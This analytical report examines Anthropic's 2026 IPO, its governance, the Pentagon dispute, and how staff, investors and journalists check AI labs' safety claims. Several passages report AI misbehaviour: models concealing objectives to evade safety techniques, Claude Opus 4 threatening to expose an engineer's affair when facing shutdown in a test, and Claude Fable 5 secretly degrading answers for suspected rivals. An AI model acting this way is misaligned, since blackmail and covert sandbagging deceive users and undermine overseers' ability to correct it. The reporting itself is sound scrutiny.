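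Anthropic could have reduced interruptions without reducing safety. Suppose the old safeguards stepped in 100 times and Anthropic removed 85 of those interruptions. If 90 of the original 100 were mistakes, it could have removed 85 without letting through anything dangerous. But if only 50 were mistakes, it must have removed at least 35 that were justified. Axios reported only the overall reductions, so we can't tell how many of the removed interruptions were mistakes.

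Anthropic also told investors that its positions on safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It mentioned investigations, worse treatment in government contracts, and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic nevertheless expects to keep speaking out and backing political groups.

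The filing also listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. A lab with no safety identity could face the same antitrust questions, so we shouldn't attribute all of Anthropic's trouble with the federal government to its caution.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

The costliest test of Anthropic's principles so far began in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

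Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. This timeline comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, Nolan reported. But on September 25 the appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's separate challenges under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The judges held, two to one, that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk.

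Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. His main evidence was three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favourable to the government. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but judging the likelihood of a rehearing also requires knowing how many similar requests it turned down.

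The lost contract itself mattered little to Anthropic's finances. It was worth up to $200 million when the Pentagon awarded it in July 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in about $184 million a day.

The greater danger was that other customers would leave. The department's ban also covers contractors' work on its systems, and Anthropic warned that some customers might demand extra protection in their contracts. There is no sign of a mass departure in Anthropic's revenue, which rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the dispute broke out, to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributed this to disappointing models and a strong rival from OpenAI.

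The dispute may still have been expensive. If it cut third-quarter sales by 5%, Anthropic lost almost $900 million, and nobody could detect that in figures growing so fast. Anthropic could not have known in February that its sales would more than double in the next quarter. The refusal was riskier than it now appears, which makes it better evidence that the company cared about those two uses of its models.

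Investors kept buying, and Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between the round it announced in February and its listing in November. Some of its private investors disliked such a public fight, but the company had no trouble replacing any who left.

The effect on recruiting is much harder to judge, because nobody has published how many people applied to Anthropic, or accepted its offers, before and after the dispute. Andrej Karpathy and John Jumper both joined within months of Hegseth's decision, so the decision did not deter everyone who had other good options. Some researchers may have applied because they admired the refusal. But labs hire from all over the world, and if officials held up visas, as Anthropic fears, the company could lose some of the people its stand attracted.

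### Who controls the company

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The descriptions below come from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and the cover of the S-1.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders and staff | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | yes |
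| F | a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects most of the board | no |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | no |
| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires it | yes |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote decides the other three. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill those three seats themselves. Anthropic told the public that holders of its Class A shares would generally be unable to change the result "regardless of how they vote".

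Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and the new votes were meant to help protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Until the listing, one director represented the investors who held preferred shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders' special share now lets them choose every director the trust does not.

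The founders can only use that share together. If most of them can't agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears if the group has fewer than three of its seven members for 90 days. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

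If shareholders object, this protects the founders equally well whether they want to delay a model or rush one. Founder control is also common among companies with no safety identity. Of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures Lichtenberg cites.

Only the trust's board majority is designed to hold the founders themselves to the mission. On the cover of the S-1, Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Four trustees were in office at the listing, and a fifth seat was empty. The four were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

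None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees may be well qualified to notice a chief executive who misleads the board, but they would probably need outside help to judge whether a model had cheated on its safety tests.

The trustees' power is also indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they choose most of the directors and can advise the company, but Anthropic states in the S-1 that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They choose their own successors, so shareholders can't simply vote them out.

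Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, though outsiders cannot study the whole arrangement because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. If he is right, the trust's independence depends partly on whom Anthropic hires. Employees who joined for the mission might refuse to help the founders weaken the trust, but those who joined for the shares might agree if the trustees were blocking a profitable model. Amodei's complaint that more people were joining for money therefore matters for governance as well as culture.

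### What the founders and the company give away

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Together the seven own about 9% of the company and would own about 2% after the donations. They would still control 50.1% of the general vote, because the votes of the founders' special share do not depend on how many other shares they hold.

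The pledges are voluntary and revocable, and would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if the founders had already given the shares to charities they did not control. Even then, a founder with $4 billion left would hardly notice the loss in everyday life, though few people in their position give away so much.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion, or roughly 5% of the company. If those shares did not exist, every other share would be worth about 5% more, so the fund costs other shareholders around $4 per share.

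This is the largest cost in the filing that we can tie to Anthropic's public purpose, and it exceeds the $65 billion the company raised in May. But it comes from giving shares away rather than from developing AI cautiously. A company could donate a twentieth of its shares and still release dangerous models, and the fund will make AI safer only if the people who run it spend the money on safety.

### How candid are the warnings?

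Nolan estimates that warnings to investors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that no insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It added that Claude increasingly does the company's research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

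The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk used to carry few consequences for Anthropic, and even helped to sell the company, but that repeating it in a prospectus made it a legal statement. The statement is now more formal, but it also protects Anthropic. If a disaster happened, the company's lawyers could point to the passage and say that investors had known, so even a lab that thought the danger remote would have good reason to include the same warning.

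Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger of AI. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, with nobody in particular responsible for it, and treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He also thought Anthropic had understated how much it would sacrifice for safety, because it wanted to have a great mission and still sound like a normal business.

The length of the warnings does not refute him, because a company can write 94 pages about risk and devote very few of them to the worst one. The word "could" is also imprecise, since it is equally accurate if the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in four. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, but a reader who knew only that AI "could" pose such a risk might reasonably imagine a far smaller number.

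But Anthropic's admissions about concealment and declining measurement are hard to describe as playing down the danger, because they bear directly on whether the company can fulfill its stated purpose.

Mowshowitz's point about sacrifice is more persuasive. Anthropic has asked at least one job applicant to imagine its shares falling to zero for the sake of safety. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, investors heard much less about that possibility. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic could be sued if it made a firm promise of sacrifice in a prospectus and later broke it. Even so, each audience heard more of what was likely to appeal to it.

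Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained in Fortune that Anthropic describes harm to other people mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic. He compared the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he helped create, and found that Anthropic mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of human skills. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm to everyone else.

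This is a little unfair as a criticism of the S-1. The law requires a prospectus to inform investors, and three of his examples of people harmed by AI do not appear to involve Anthropic's products: a Dutch person wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined, and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing text, a job that Time magazine linked to ChatGPT.

Chakravorti's complaint is much stronger when applied to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and he notes that Anthropic's reports describe its efforts more than its results. One could expect a company that presents itself as built for humanity's benefit to publish at least as much about harm to the public as about harm to its shareholders.

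### What did investors respond to?

On November 17 Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it offered 980 million at $83. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that trading opened on November 19 at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion. By the close on November 20 the shares had fallen to $88.91, still 7% above the offer price.

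The prospect of human extinction did not deter investors, but it is harder to show that they were paying for safety. The price was about 22 times Anthropic's annual sales, estimated by multiplying third-quarter revenue by four. In May, investors had paid about 21 times annualised revenue. The higher valuation therefore mostly reflects higher sales, which leaves little room for a growing premium on safety.

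The clearest reaction to a single piece of news also concerned revenue. When Anthropic's third-quarter sales came out, prediction markets implied that the company's value had dropped by about 4%, according to Mowshowitz. Traders had already heard that the company was having difficulties, so the drop may understate how much revenue mattered to them. No one has published a comparable estimate for news about safety.

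Some of the largest buyers had obvious commercial motives. Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC's investment arm bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the public offering. Zinner reported that five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Google's and AMD's purchases also counted towards financing they had already promised.

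The company's unusual structure did not visibly lower the price either, despite earlier doubts at Axios and PitchBook (2026). Investors paid more than the expected price for shares that gave them almost no influence. They might have paid still more for an ordinary company with the same sales, but nobody can observe that price.

Investors could read some of the safety warnings as good news. In the same amendment that disclosed its third-quarter loss, Anthropic warned that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its research. People worried about AI would take this to mean that a dangerous threshold was close, but an investor who had read the business plan could take it as a sign that the plan was working.

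## Do investors and recruits check safety claims more than journalists do?

Employees have found more of the known gaps between what AI labs say about safety and what they do than anyone else has. Journalists usually hear about these gaps from insiders, but are the most likely to publish them. Job candidates rely on much the same public information as journalists. Investors can demand private information, but they have rarely exposed a problem.

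| | Candidates and staff | Investors | Journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | little before joining, a lot afterwards | whatever the company agrees to show | whatever insiders leak |
| Technical knowledge | often expert | often borrowed from advisers | usually general |
| Time to check | weeks before joining, years afterwards | days to months | hours to months |
| Loss if they wrongly trust a lab | years of work, and perhaps the value of their shares | one investment among many | some embarrassment |
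| Freedom to publish | contracts, shares and friendships discourage it | confidentiality agreements usually prevent it | wide, within libel law |

Newsrooms have more reason to check accusations against a lab than praise for it, because a journalist who wrongly accuses a lab of lying may be sued, while one who repeats the lab's false claim about its own caution can blame the lab. This makes it easy for a lab's safety claims to be published unchecked.

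### How the press covers AI companies

Early research found that AI coverage mostly followed the industry's lead. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of reporting by six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles centred on companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. It also describes a Canadian study that found very few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that treated AI as an economic story.

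Most of that research predates ChatGPT. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The newspaper tended to treat these insiders as the experts and academics as sceptics. Barakat also found that it cast some organisations as heroes and others as villains, and gave Anthropic and OpenAI as an example. A lab cast as a hero can gain a reputation for safety even if no one has tested its models.

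Reporters who expose a company normally quote its executives too, so the 67% figure does not measure gullibility. A more useful measure would be how often reporters compare a company's claims with independent evidence. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* comes closer to measuring this. It covered ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024 and found that scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often, so industry does not dominate everywhere. But it found few independent assessments of how the technology works.

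Coverage has since become gloomier, at least in North America. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that AI stories there emphasise caution more than stories elsewhere do, though much of the difference reflects how negative North American news is in general.

A reporter can write a gloomy story about AI and still repeat a company's claims unchecked. If Dario Amodei warns that AI could kill everyone and a reporter only relays the warning, the article still flatters his lab, which is known for worrying about AI. Bode (2026), in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, complains that American reporters often pass on executives' claims with no context, correction or challenge.

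Reporters can also mistake what a company promised for what it did. When Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Axios (2026) reported that the company had previously "paused development of potentially dangerous models". The old policy had committed Anthropic to pause in certain circumstances, but there is no public record that it ever did.

Companies' statements are easier to measure than their actions. In June 2026 the Financial Times counted the words about risk, regulation and restrictions in that year's public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Anthropic and Amodei used 5 such words in every 1,000, against 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The count indicates how strongly each company presents itself as worried about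 AI, but it doesn't measure how carefully either company tests its models.

Some of the most damaging stories start with the labs' own disclosures. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4 in which the model, facing shutdown in a fictional scenario, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. Fortune (2025) reported a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Such a backlash gives rival labs a reason to publish fewer bad results. SSI has published no results, so it has never faced a story like this.

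### Time, access and money

Kelsey Piper, who began covering OpenAI for Vox in 2018, attributes much of the weakness of technology reporting to falling advertising income. She told McKenzie in the interview *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper* that many reporters never develop real expertise, and that targets for the number and kind of stories they write make good work harder. Grants funded her section of Vox when it began, so it was under less pressure to attract readers.

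Reporters have also lost some of their access. Companies can now post their side of a story on social media, and some ignore reporters' questions. McKenzie, who used to work in communications at the payments company Stripe, thought many people in technology had stopped cooperating because they no longer expected fair treatment. Some former New York Times employees told Piper that the paper wanted its technology reporters to look for failings, though others there said they felt no such pressure. A newsroom that looks for failings may examine a lab's safety claims more closely, but the lab then has less reason to share information with it.

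Grants can create conflicts of interest. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for early-career reporters to work at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and Time. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risk, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). In 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC revealed that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profit critics. OpenAI complained that one of the groups in the story helped fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure.

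Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and its fellows have published scoops critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Coefficient Giving, which has helped fund Tarbell, gets its money largely from Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic.

Labs and investors also own media outlets. OpenAI bought the technology show *TBPN* in spring 2026 for more than $100 million, and Andreessen Horowitz, one of SSI's first backers, produces its own podcast, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*.

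### OpenAI's exit agreements

When Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, outsiders noticed how little former employees would say about the company, and some suspected a legal reason. In *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*, forum users asked one former employee directly. Piper had heard years earlier that OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it, and when she investigated, she learned how the company got them to sign.

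On May 17, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported that the agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the equity they had already earned, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo confirmed publicly that he had given up a great deal of money by refusing. Other insiders let Piper see their correspondence with OpenAI. The most useful correspondence came from people who had insisted on email when the company suggested discussing the terms by phone.

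Before publishing, Piper emailed OpenAI exactly what she had found and asked to see the agreement. OpenAI did not reply. After the article appeared, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

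The next day Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it. He added that it was "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI" (Fortune, 2024).

Readers did not have to take Altman's word for this, because Piper kept reporting. Insiders had leaked hundreds of pages of documents, and Vox published the most important ones on May 22. The incorporation papers of the company that handled staff equity, which Altman had signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' holdings or stop them from selling. A separation letter signed by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, stated plainly that departing staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Kwon had told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that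 his team had noticed it only about a month before.

The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days, and when one asked for another week, a representative refused. After one former employee turned down the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI warned that anyone who did not sign could not take part in its organised share sales, the only realistic way for staff to turn their equity into cash.

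Altman's signature made his account much harder to believe. Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, wrote that "there's just no way senior leaders didn't know", according to Business Insider. But the signature doesn't prove that Altman lied, because chief executives sign long documents they have not read closely.

Within days, OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit documents and began releasing former staff from it, except those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Piper was confident that OpenAI had contacted nearly everyone and that most had not mentioned it publicly. Outsiders still could not be sure what a former employee's silence meant.

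In June a group of whistleblowers accused OpenAI of prioritizing profit and growth. Kokotajlo, one of the group, said the company was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Hundreds of people had individually faced OpenAI's exit terms since 2019, and most had signed. OpenAI dropped the terms less than a week after Vox published them.

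### Who found the gaps?

The table lists seven cases in which a lab's conduct fell short of its safety claims or was hard to reconcile with them. Only the last is new to this report. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page document about its testing and safeguards. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic disclosed in the fine print that the model would give worse answers, without telling the user, if it judged that they were using it to develop a rival frontier system.

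| What happened | Who found it first | Who made it public | What recruits or investors visibly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, which had seemed reluctant to push the frontier, pitched a model ten times as capable as the best available | investors who received the pitch | TechCrunch, April 2023 | investors put in $450 million |
| OpenAI's superalignment team got far less computing power than promised | the team | Fortune, May 2024 | Leike resigned |
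| OpenAI, which claimed to be unusually accountable, silenced former staff | departing staff | Piper, May 2024 | Kokotajlo refused to sign |
| Anthropic had secret agreements of its own | departing staff | Habryka, July 2024 | nothing known |
| Anthropic quietly stopped promising to define each safety level in advance | a reporter | the same reporter, May 2025 | nothing known |
| Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | staff who saw early drafts | Anthropic, February 2026 | investors put in $65 billion three months later |
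| Claude Fable 5 secretly gave some users worse answers | outside researchers, within hours | Anthropic, in the fine print, June 2026 | nothing known, though Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible |

Staff were the first to discover the problem in four of the seven cases and journalists in one, but journalists published four of the seven. Three of the four problems that staff discovered concerned how a lab had treated its own people, which staff could hardly have missed. All seven cases involve contracts, budgets, plans or written policies, where someone could compare a promise with a document. Nobody in these cases caught a lab hiding evidence that a model was dangerous, so the table provides little evidence about who would notice if one did.

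The public record undercounts checks by investors and recruits. A candidate who asks three friends about a lab, dislikes the answers and takes another job leaves no trace in it. We know Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic only because Dai later wrote about it. Even many refusals at once might not show in the amount a lab raises. If investors offer $30 billion for a $10 billion round, those behind $20 billion of the offers could withdraw over safety and the lab would still raise the full amount.

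There are no rows for SSI, which may only reflect how little it has promised or published.

### The case for insiders and the case for journalists

Some insiders understand the technology, see the evidence and make large personal sacrifices to act on it, as Kokotajlo did. Few reporters could tell from a model's test results whether a lab had been careless, and even those few would need someone to leak the results.

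Large technical investors can also find problems. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos, and Anthropic suspended both worldwide. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces the order to a report that Amazon's chief executive took to the White House, describing a jailbreak, or a way around a model's safeguards. The flaw may not have been serious, since Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the public account of the jailbreak, thought the model was working as intended. But Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest shareholders, and it went to the government at some risk to its own investment.

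Few investors have Amazon's expertise, and most seem to pay little attention even to published independent assessments. SaferAI, an independent group that grades how AI companies manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, within a week of the company replacing some numerical safety thresholds with vaguer ones. A year later, it cut the score to 1.7, but Anthropic's valuation kept rising steeply. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors had no reason to react, because Anthropic lost no contracts and faced no lawsuits over a bad grade.

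The argument for journalists is that what insiders know helps nobody else until somebody publishes it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) notes that journalists, unlike a company's own researchers, are structurally independent of the company and can report harms even when doing so conflicts with its goals. They can also publish evidence without naming its source.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows why that matters. Three days after he warned that people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, four venture capitalists discussed him on their podcast, *All-In*. Columbia Journalism Review reported that one of them, David Sacks, asked what new evidence Coxon had brought and dismissed the warning as "all just vibes". The question was reasonable, though the hosts also speculated that Coxon was part of a plot. An employee who answered Sacks's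 question by publishing internal documents could face a lawsuit. If the employee instead gave them to a reporter, who checked them and published the important ones, sceptics would have stronger evidence to judge than one person's word.

Most investors appear to check safety claims less than a good investigative reporter does, although they could ask for much more information. Staff check more closely than journalists, but job candidates probably do not. Many candidates could understand a lab's test results, but they have no more right to see them than a reporter has.

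### One belief counted three times

Each group also treats the other groups' trust in a lab as evidence. Investors look at who works there, and job candidates may assume that famous investors have checked it. A reporter who wants to show that Anthropic takes safety seriously can mention the researchers who joined it and the investors who praised its values, and later candidates and investors may find the article reassuring.

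Suppose someone thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that each group is twice as likely to trust it if it is careful. If all three groups have checked independently, their trust should change the odds from 1:1 to

2 × 2 × 2 = 8:1,

which is an 89% chance that the lab is careful. If investors and reporters have only copied the staff, there is one piece of evidence, the odds are 2:1 and the chance is 67%. If the staff believed their leaders without checking, even 67% is too high.

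Critics can make the same mistake. In 2025 two non-profit watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files*, which Nolan (2025) described as drawing on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. If readers treat an insider's complaint, a news story about it and the watchdogs' summary of that story as three warnings, they have counted one complaint three times. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm caused by AI, also takes many of its reports from newspapers, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*.

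All three groups also depend on research by the companies themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, with papers from six leading American universities. Between January 2020 and March 2025 the universities published more than twice as many papers, but company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22. The companies also led in total citations, and their lead was greater still in research on safety and reliability. Their papers may well deserve the attention, but if a candidate, a fund's technical adviser and a reporter all judge Anthropic by its own papers, their agreement is hardly independent.

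A person's trust in a company adds evidence only if that person has seen something others have not. NVIDIA had seen SSI's research, so its investment was new evidence that the work was promising, though not that it was safe. A researcher who joins SSI, or a reporter who calls it promising, because NVIDIA invested adds no further evidence.
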